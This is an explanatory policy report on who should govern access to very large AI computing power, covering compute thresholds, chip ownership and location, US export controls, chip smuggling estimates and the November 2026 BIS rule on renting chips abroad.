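# Who Should Govern Access to Very Large Computing Power: National Governments, a UN Agency or a Non-Profit Coordinator

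## Very large computing power and what it means to govern access to it

Compute, short for computing power, means either the number and speed of the chips someone can use or the total number of operations those chips perform. Companies train and run the most capable AI systems on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a large city. Few organisations can afford such a data centre. Since 2022, governments have restricted exports of AI chips, funded domestic computing and written laws that impose duties on developers who use more than a set amount of compute. Whoever decides who gets the chips has some control over AI. A national government, a UN agency or a private non-profit like the one that coordinates the internet's names and addresses could make that decision.

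### From one chip to a training run

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, while the size of a computation is the total number of FLOP it takes. Most of the legal limits below are set in total FLOP.

A cluster is a group of AI chips wired together to work on one task. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers usually keep a cluster on one site because chips lose time when they exchange data over long distances. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. The chips process the data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, for weeks or months. Training takes more FLOP when there are more weights and more data.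 Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes compute, but a count of training FLOP doesn't include it.

The size of a run is the product of four numbers:

total FLOP = chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 of them could do at most about 10^20 FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation they would do about 3.5 × 10^19. A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so it would use about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in total.

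A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and state laws in California and New York set theirs at 10^26. For scale, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and its GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, and thinks a run of 2 × 10^29 possible by 2030. The example cluster would need these times:

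| Run or threshold | Total FLOP | Time on the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 × 10^21 | about 1 minute |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | 3.3 days |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 6.6 days |
| California and New York thresholds | 10^26 | 33 days |
| The 90-day run | 2.7 × 10^26 | 90 days |
| Belfield's possible run by 2030 | 2 × 10^29 | about 180 years |

A cluster of this size was once the largest in the world. According to Epoch AI, a San Francisco research group that tracks the inputs to AI, the Colossus 1 data centre held the record in September 2024 with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and the record has doubled every seven months since. Epoch AI projected that its successor, Colossus 2, would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If the owner used all of them for one run at the same utilisation, the run would pass the European threshold in about six hours and the American ones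 in under two and a half days.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the EU Act presumes a model above 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Crossing this threshold does not make the model illegal, but its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 also covered hardware, requiring reports on clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough internal networking. The example cluster is exactly at that speed threshold. A second order revoked the first in January 2025.

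The European and American thresholds have two weaknesses. First, the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, on Ansari's figures, while the threshold in the EU Act stays the same until someone amends it. At that pace, the tenfold gap between the two thresholds equals about twenty months of growth. Second, the compute totals come from the developers, and neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical means of checking that a reported total is right or that a developer has reported every run it should.

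### Who owns the chips and where they stand

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Governments own little of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the share held by governments and universities has shrunk as companies built larger machines. A state that wants to govern compute must therefore do so mostly through laws that apply to machines it does not own.

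The company that owns a chip may not be the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts such chips under the cloud company's name. For Colossus 1, the record holder of 2024, Epoch lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user. Some arrangements involve more companies. For one planned phase of a large site at Abilene, Texas, a 2025 table by Epoch AI listed an expected arrangement in which Oracle would lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. A regulator who asks whose cluster it is could get three correct answers. Epoch now keeps separate counts for this reason, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) distinguishes how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it.

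Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs and production records. The American share is rising and reached 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, which uses the same data. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but its share of compute is lower because many of them are slower models. An older count, from May 2025, put about three-quarters of the compute in clusters then operating in the US and 15% in China. That count covers finished clusters and Epoch AI's newer figures cover new chips, but the US shares are similar.

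The largest single sites are also American. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and Abilene at 824. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch ranks Colossus 2 first in the world by computing capacity, and estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

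In most countries, a national law on AI training clusters would have nothing to apply to, because they have no such clusters. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports an Oxford study that counted cloud regions, which are groups of large interconnected data centres that a provider offers to customers. Of 225 regions, 132 had AI chips, and these were in 33 countries. Only 24 countries had infrastructure for training AI.

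### Four properties that make chips governable

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argued in 2024 that regulators can govern AI better through compute than through data, algorithms or finished models. Their reasons were that compute can be detected and measured, access to it can be withheld, and its supply chain is concentrated.

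Very large computing power is detectable because frontier training takes thousands of chips in one large building that uses a lot of electricity. Epoch's work is decent evidence for this, since it finds sites from satellite images, building permits and company statements, without any legal power to enter them. It can also work out a site's approximate power from its visible cooling equipment, and estimates that about 80% of these figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The many sites below 100 megawatts are much harder to find. Knowing a site's power also doesn't reveal what its chips are computing. Ansari points out that AI training and a climate simulation can look alike from their electricity use.

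Excludability is simpler. A chip is a physical object, and people can't use one unless they have it or have an account with someone who does. Algorithms and trained models are harder to restrict because anyone who gets hold of the files can copy them. Renting complicates this a little, since customers can use chips on another continent over a network (remote access), but the provider can still close their accounts.

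Compute can be quantified by counting chips and multiplying by their rated speed. Epoch's "H100-equivalent" compares unlike chips by their top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but acknowledges that it is rough, since memory and software also affect a chip's value. Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but they use a count of operations as a proxy because, as Belfield argues, developers often find out what a model can do only after training it.

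The concentration of the supply chain is the most striking of the four. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Nvidia chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute. Belfield compares this with nuclear goods. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three. Whoever governs compute could therefore begin with a handful of firms. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last, and that more ambitious hardware controls need years of development, perhaps about as many years as the concentration will last.

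### The doubt about efficiency

These facts about chips matter for AI only as long as capable AI needs a lot of chips, and the main objection to compute governance is that this dependence is weakening. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress among the limits of their proposal. Belfield goes further, granting that large improvements in algorithms, or in training across distant sites, would leave his proposed institutions "much less motivating".

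Better algorithms get the same result with fewer operations. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B does about as well on several benchmarks as xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters (also called weights). OLMo's developers achieved this by cleaning and selecting the training data. Training compute depends on the amount of data as well as model size, so OLMo did not necessarily take 90 times less compute to train, and several benchmarks don't measure everything a model can do. The comparison does show that a rule covering only the biggest models can miss a fairly strong one.

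ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the US has about 16 times China's compute for training AI, while the best Chinese models trail the American ones by only about six and a half months. The institute attributes much of the narrowness of this gap to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, sometimes a competitor's. Distillation works only if somebody has already trained the larger model. A lack of compute therefore seems to hold back developers who copy existing models much less than it holds back those who build the first ones, and a rule that aims to keep a capability from certain developers altogether will become outdated sooner than one that aims to monitor the leading developers.

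Distributed training means splitting one training run between clusters in different places. If it worked well at the largest scale, a developer could rent many inconspicuous, medium-sized sites, each from a different provider, so that no provider saw the whole run. Ansari reports that software designed to recognise AI training from power use and network traffic has been right 95% of the time in a cooperative setting. It is less accurate when the work is spread over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who wants to hide.

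Developers still act as if large clusters matter. They keep breaking the record for the largest single site, and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The growth in chip sales is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of those chips serve advertising, search and existing customers. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Still, the owner of a large cluster can adopt a better algorithm as easily as the owner of a small one. More efficient algorithms are therefore a more serious problem for a fixed threshold in a statute than for the general idea that the biggest clusters deserve the most attention.

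### Three meanings of governing access

"Governing access to compute" can mean at least three things, which need different powers. Sastry and colleagues call them visibility, enforcement and allocation.

The first part of governing access is knowing who has compute and roughly what they do with it. A registry of chips would help, as would a duty to report large training runs and a know-your-customer rule, which requires a provider to establish who its customer is before serving them. A body that does only this needs good records and some reason for people to answer truthfully, but it doesn't need the power to stop anyone.

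The power to permit or refuse use is stronger. Its familiar form is the export control, a national rule that requires a licence to send listed goods abroad. Sastry and colleagues also discuss less familiar forms, such as chips with built-in limits on how many others they can connect to, or a lock that blocks a training run until several parties agree to it. A licence requirement means little, however, if the authority cannot tell who ended up with the chips.

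Governing access can also mean sharing computing power, for example by giving a university time on a public machine or directing some of the world's compute to countries that have none. The paper defines allocation more broadly, to include slowing or speeding up AI as a whole. Sharing compute requires either a supply of one's own or the power to direct other people's. With five companies holding 71% of the total, most public bodies have neither.

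The paper warns that compute governance can leak commercial secrets, intrude on privacy and concentrate power in the governing body, and for these reasons it recommends leaving small-scale computing alone. A body that knows where every large cluster is and can switch some of them off would itself need oversight, so it matters a good deal whom that body answers to.

There are three candidates for governing access to very large computing power. National governments can pass laws, license exports and send inspectors, and they answer to their own voters or rulers. A UN agency would get its powers from a treaty or a decision of member states and would answer to those states. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that nuclear material stays out of weapons, works in much the same way. A non-profit coordinator would be a private body modeled on the Internet Corporation for Assigned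 Names and Numbers (ICANN), which works through contracts and answers to a community of companies, engineers, civil society and governments.

### The argument from borders

The usual case against leaving the matter to any single government runs as follows:

1. Chips and customers cross borders.
2. A state's legal power to inspect stops at its border.
3. Therefore a state cannot know what others do with compute elsewhere.

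China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling. Chinese firms also use computing power in other countries remotely, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's AI compute is abroad.

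The second premise concerns jurisdiction. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins describe compute governance as states regulating the compute inside their own territory. On that model, a country's powers depend on the compute it hosts, and most countries host very little.

Supporters of this conclusion can point to the wide disagreement between estimates of China's total computing power. In the spring of 2026, ChinaTalk got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents from each of two independent methods, but still called the answer "unknowable for any tight ranges", chiefly because of smuggling and remote access. Later that year, the Institute for Progress put the figure at 4.6 million, though growth in the months between may account for some of the difference. These are outsiders' estimates of how many chips a country has, whereas the argument is mostly about a different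 kind of knowledge, such as an inspector's account of what one cluster did last month.

A state that controls the supply of chips can attach conditions to their use abroad. It can grant a licence only if the buyer agrees to report who uses the chips, and withhold the next shipment if the buyer fails to do so. The United States imposes such conditions through its chip export rules and, since November 2026, through a rule on foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Belfield proposes a treaty that would also make supply conditional. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

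## United States export controls on AI chips

The United States has gone further than any other country in controlling computing power abroad. Since October 2022 it has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, even for chips that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan. The controls let the US government block a sale, but they are much less useful for finding out where a chip is a year after it is sold.

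### How US law reaches chips made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls. It publishes a list of goods and the destinations for which each needs a licence. An exporter applies to BIS, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods, wherever they are.

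BIS decides which chips count as advanced mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying each speed by its bit length makes the two comparable. The original limit was 4,800, which Nvidia's A100 chip slightly exceeds.

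| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Licence required since October 2022 |
| H800 | about 990 | about 15,800 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Licence required since April 2025, granted from that summer |
| H200 | about 990 | about 15,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
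| B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | Not allowed |

Ordinary export controls cover goods that leave the country, but the foreign direct product rule extends US law to chips made elsewhere. Under this rule, a foreign-made item falls under US export law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC depends on American machines and software, so it needs American permission to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese customer, even though the seller, the buyer and the chip have never been in the United States.

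TSMC obeys the rule because it could not easily replace its American suppliers. The rule would not apply to a chipmaker that used no American equipment or software.

The law also covers sellers who avoid finding out whether a sale breaks the rules. In a March 2026 letter that the Senate Banking Committee published, senators pointed out that "knowledge" of a violation includes being aware that one is highly probable, and that the government can infer this awareness from a seller's wilful avoidance of the facts. This matters because, as *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) explains, a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

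### From two limits to a worldwide licence

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both total processing performance (TPP) and the speed of its connection to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the restricted models but had slower connections. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s to train the predecessor of R1, the model that drew wide attention in January 2025.

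In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and added a lower tier of restricted chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400. It also extended the licence requirement to about forty more countries and to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. Nvidia then released the H20, which it designed to fall just under the new limits, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. China bought almost $18 billion of H20s before BIS imposed a licence requirement on them in April 2025.

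The AI Diffusion rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, was the most ambitious version of the controls. It required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import more or less freely, while China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries could expect refusal. Each other country, including India, Poland and Switzerland, could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 790 million from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, or half of the Colossus 1 cluster.

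Data centre operators could exceed the caps if BIS approved them as "validated end users". Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains that this gave Washington so much leverage because BIS, by restricting everyone first and then granting exemptions, could make operators track their chips worldwide and report on them regularly. If the rule had lasted, the US government would have had something close to a register of the world's large AI clusters outside China, kept by the companies that owned them. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models.

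On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, so the caps never limited any shipments. The Commerce Department said the rule burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

### The H200 licences

Policy towards China loosened too. The administration allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, to approved Chinese customers. The conditions BIS published in January 2026 included a third-party review and a limit tied to sales to American customers, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Trump also tied approval to a 25% fee for the US government, so the government would earn money from each sale it allowed.

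Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Their figures come from records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released. The Pentagon now counts Tencent and Alibaba among China's military companies. Nvidia and AMD had delivered none of the approved chips by 11 May. Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China, though it still sold $2.4 billion worth of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October.

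The number of chips delivered can fall far below the number the government has licensed. Counting licences would have greatly overstated China's gain in computing power, at least up to May.

### How many chips reached China anyway

Tavenner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, without saying who made it. The estimate almost certainly comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median of 466,000 chips and a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Many of the chips were newer and faster than the H100, so Epoch puts their combined computing power at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median computing power is about a third of China's total and 3% of the world's.

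Epoch made the estimate in two ways and blended the results. The first starts with chips leaving the legitimate supply chain. Epoch listed public allegations from indictments and investigative journalism, which covered about 157,000 chips. It discounted that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling. Its median guess is that journalists and investigators have found about a quarter of the smuggling. This method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

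The other method estimates sales on the black market inside China by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips. This gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents after an adjustment for buyers who bypass the vendors.

The two results are close, which is mildly reassuring, but both rely on guesses. Epoch considers it possible that investigators have found 80% of the smuggling, which would make the true total a quarter larger than the known cases, or 10%, which would make it ten times as large.

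Other estimates give less independent support than they seem to. Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. One of their inputs was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for restricted chips. From these data, which they called patchy, they inferred a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to reach its own estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents over two years, and Epoch used much of CNAS's method for the market side of its model. If CNAS misjudged the size of the market, all three estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

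None of these totals includes chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

The prosecutions provide firmer but smaller numbers. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged several people connected with Supermicro, an American server manufacturer, over the alleged diversion of about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips. Prosecutors explicitly allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and Epoch reads other passages of the indictment as suggesting that at least half of all the chips did. In another case, a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that prosecutors believe arrived in China. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) also lists a case over exports and attempted exports of $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

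Tighter rules seem to have increased smuggling. In written testimony to the House science committee, Allen said he had found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, when BIS blocked sales of the H800 to China. Industry sources told him that large operations were running by early 2024. The Financial Times, whose reporting Epoch uses, found that over $1 billion worth of chips reached China illegally between April and July 2025, while H20 sales were blocked. Some of this increase is to be expected, because Chinese companies had no reason to buy chips on the black market when Nvidia could legally sell them the same ones.

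The controls have had some effect despite smuggling, since black-market buyers pay more for chips. Epoch reports resale prices of up to twice the manufacturer's. But smuggling does show that BIS cannot make sure chips stay where its licences allow. The bureau relies on trade data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks at foreign sites. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some suspect shipments, according to *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), a Reuters report published by The Nation Thailand. These methods have led to indictments, but Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers, for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

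The foreign direct product rule has also been evaded. Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. If so, even a manufacturer with strong reasons to obey American law didn't always know who was really buying its chips.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia's reply

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based data centre company and was a major Nvidia customer. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch quotes. Nvidia's inspection of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. The difference of 50,000 might be chips in China, chips in storage or an error in one of the counts, so Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none, some or all of them were diverted. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all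 the products it had supplied.

The official investigation has been slow. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he learned in 2024 of government inquiries into Megaspeed, and that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025. Commerce agents spent months on the case before the Justice Department took it over in late 2025. Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. It has not published evidence that Megaspeed sent chips to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

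In October 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson said that authorities and the media had identified "insignificant diversion" of its products, according to Mint's *Nvidia share price slips 3%*. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. He said that the company had no proof against Megaspeed but was investigating. He blamed a complicated supply chain in which the chips went astray somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

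The publicly alleged cases of diversion amount to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is a little over 1% of the world's AI compute on Epoch's figures, so it matters little to Nvidia's sales, but it equals about a quarter of the compute that China imported legally or made itself. Because the controls exist to limit China's computing power, the second comparison is the right one, and by that measure the diversion is significant even without counting undiscovered cases.

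Huang's account of the supply chain is more persuasive, and it gives more reason to doubt that the controls can be enforced. If the manufacturer can't trace its own chips through three layers of customers, a bureau in Washington with fewer records is unlikely to do better.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress has been trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. Representative Brian Mast's AI Overwatch Act is modelled on the review of major arms sales. Under the version he introduced, Commerce would have to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China, and Congress could block the licence by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. The president could veto such a resolution, however, and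 Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

The version now before Congress is tougher. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent, which may reflect a different draft. The bill also has provisions against Chinese companies renting such chips abroad, a practice already restricted by a November 2026 Commerce Department rule.

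Senators had put the bill into their version of the annual defence bill in July, and the scandal over Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive then gave it considerable momentum. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final text. Its companion measures are the Chip Security Act, which covers tracking exported chips, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. As of 4 December 2026, none of the three was law because Congress still had to pass the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for half a century.

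### Whose politics?

Between January 2025 and December 2026, US policy went from requiring licences for exports to almost the whole world, to no caps, to allowing H200 sales to China, to a likely ban on better chips. One objection is that rules that change this often follow one country's politics and can't serve as a system for governing compute. Lobbying adds to the problem. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips, but negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill after the White House opposed it. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against it.

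Defenders of the controls can reply that the central restriction has been more stable than the headlines suggest. Since October 2022, neither administration has let China buy Nvidia's newest generation of chips at full specification. Trump approved the H200 only after the faster Blackwell chips were on sale, and he has repeatedly backed keeping Blackwells from China. A statute would also be harder to reverse than a Commerce Department rule. And an elected government is supposed to change course when voters or their representatives object, as Congress is now doing.

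This is a fair answer for Americans, but it is not much use to Poland or Malaysia, whose access to chips depends on American elections in which their citizens cannot vote. A country that planned a large data centre around its cap in January 2025 found four months later that the cap was gone, and it had no say in either decision. The objection is therefore stronger against the United States governing the world's compute than against its use of export controls for its own security.

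### Will China build its own?

Another objection, from Nvidia and AMD, concerns whether the controls can last. They argue that overly broad restrictions speed up China's development of its own chips and shut American companies out of the market, as Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill* reports. Both companies would profit from looser rules, but they could still be right. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI accelerator servers at 55% in 2025, down from about 95% in 2022, with Chinese makers at 41%. Mills writes for a small news site, so the figures may be rough, but the trend is hard to doubt.

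The usual reply is that China cannot yet make enough chips. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, Huawei can produce only 200,000 AI chips a year, while annual Chinese demand for the H20 alone was an estimated 1.8 million. Huawei is only one Chinese maker, and its capacity figure is likely to be out of date soon. But the size of the smuggling trade also suggests a shortage, since few companies would pay black-market prices for Nvidia chips if equally good Chinese ones were plentiful.

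Selling more American chips also may not slow China's effort to build its own chip industry. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip, so it has probably decided to build that industry regardless. If so, looser controls would give China more compute now without keeping it dependent on American suppliers for long.

Controls on chipmaking equipment are likely to matter more over time than controls on the chips themselves. The Match Act would have US officials negotiate with allies over equipment sales to China, and then direct the administration to apply American controls to foreign companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue from China. This would apply the extraterritorial method of the foreign direct product rule one step further up the supply chain. It may give the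 United States several more years of influence. But a chip that a Chinese factory makes with Chinese equipment needs no American licence, and the United States would have no more say over its use than any other foreign government.

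## Controls on renting AI chips abroad

A Chinese company that is barred from buying Nvidia's best chips can still use them by renting them from a data centre in another country. Its engineers send programs and data over a network to, say, Malaysia, and get a trained model back, while the chips never enter China. In November 2026 BIS began to require a licence for large rentals of this kind. The agency relies on the companies that sell and host the chips to find out who the customers are.

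### How the gap arose

Export law traditionally covers goods, software and technology that someone sends abroad, and a customer who rents a chip receives none of these. For this reason, BIS once advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. But according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), this wording did not expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold their use. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. Smugglers probably took some of those chips to China, though there was less reason to smuggle a chip when renting it seemed legal.

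BIS has tried to discourage Chinese companies from renting AI chips abroad. In May 2025 it warned that supplying a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Its January 2026 terms for selling chips to China, published in the Federal Register, require the buyer to screen its own customers so that banned parties cannot use the chips remotely. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries, wherever they are, need a licence to receive advanced chips, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company would therefore need a licence to buy the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, but it could apparently still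 rent them from an independent Singaporean company.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS filed its new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, which means that companies must obey it while BIS is still collecting comments, in this case for 60 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it at all. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

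The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender has "knowledge" that the data centre will give a restricted company access to a "significant volume" of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The rule also covers servers that contain the chips. A foreign-made chip that is subject to US export law remains subject to it when built into a foreign-made server.

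A significant volume is a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750, citing TechCrunch. That many chips is small by the standards of frontier AI. At 35% utilisation, 760 H100s would do about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a fifth of the European Union's threshold, and would take over a year to reach the threshold.

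A customer cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing its order between two buildings. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, including sites that share resources or balance workloads. A company that rented 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers would be harder to catch. If it used them all for one training run, it would arguably be linking the sites itself, but the providers might not know.

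The rule also covers customers who are not themselves restricted if they use the computing power to train or supply models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). For example, a Singaporean start-up could not avoid the rule by renting the chips itself and handing the finished model to a client in Beijing.

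National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists duties for several kinds of company:

| Company | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Supplier of chips or servers to a foreign data centre | Check whether the data centre's customers have owners in restricted countries, and keep records of the data centre's own customer checks. Get a licence if a restricted company will exceed the threshold; if no licence is needed, warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one. |
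| Data centre that was already serving a restricted company above the threshold | Get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. |
| Data centre that takes on such a customer later | Get a licence, even for chips it already has. |
| Company relying on the exemption for recommender systems | File with BIS. |

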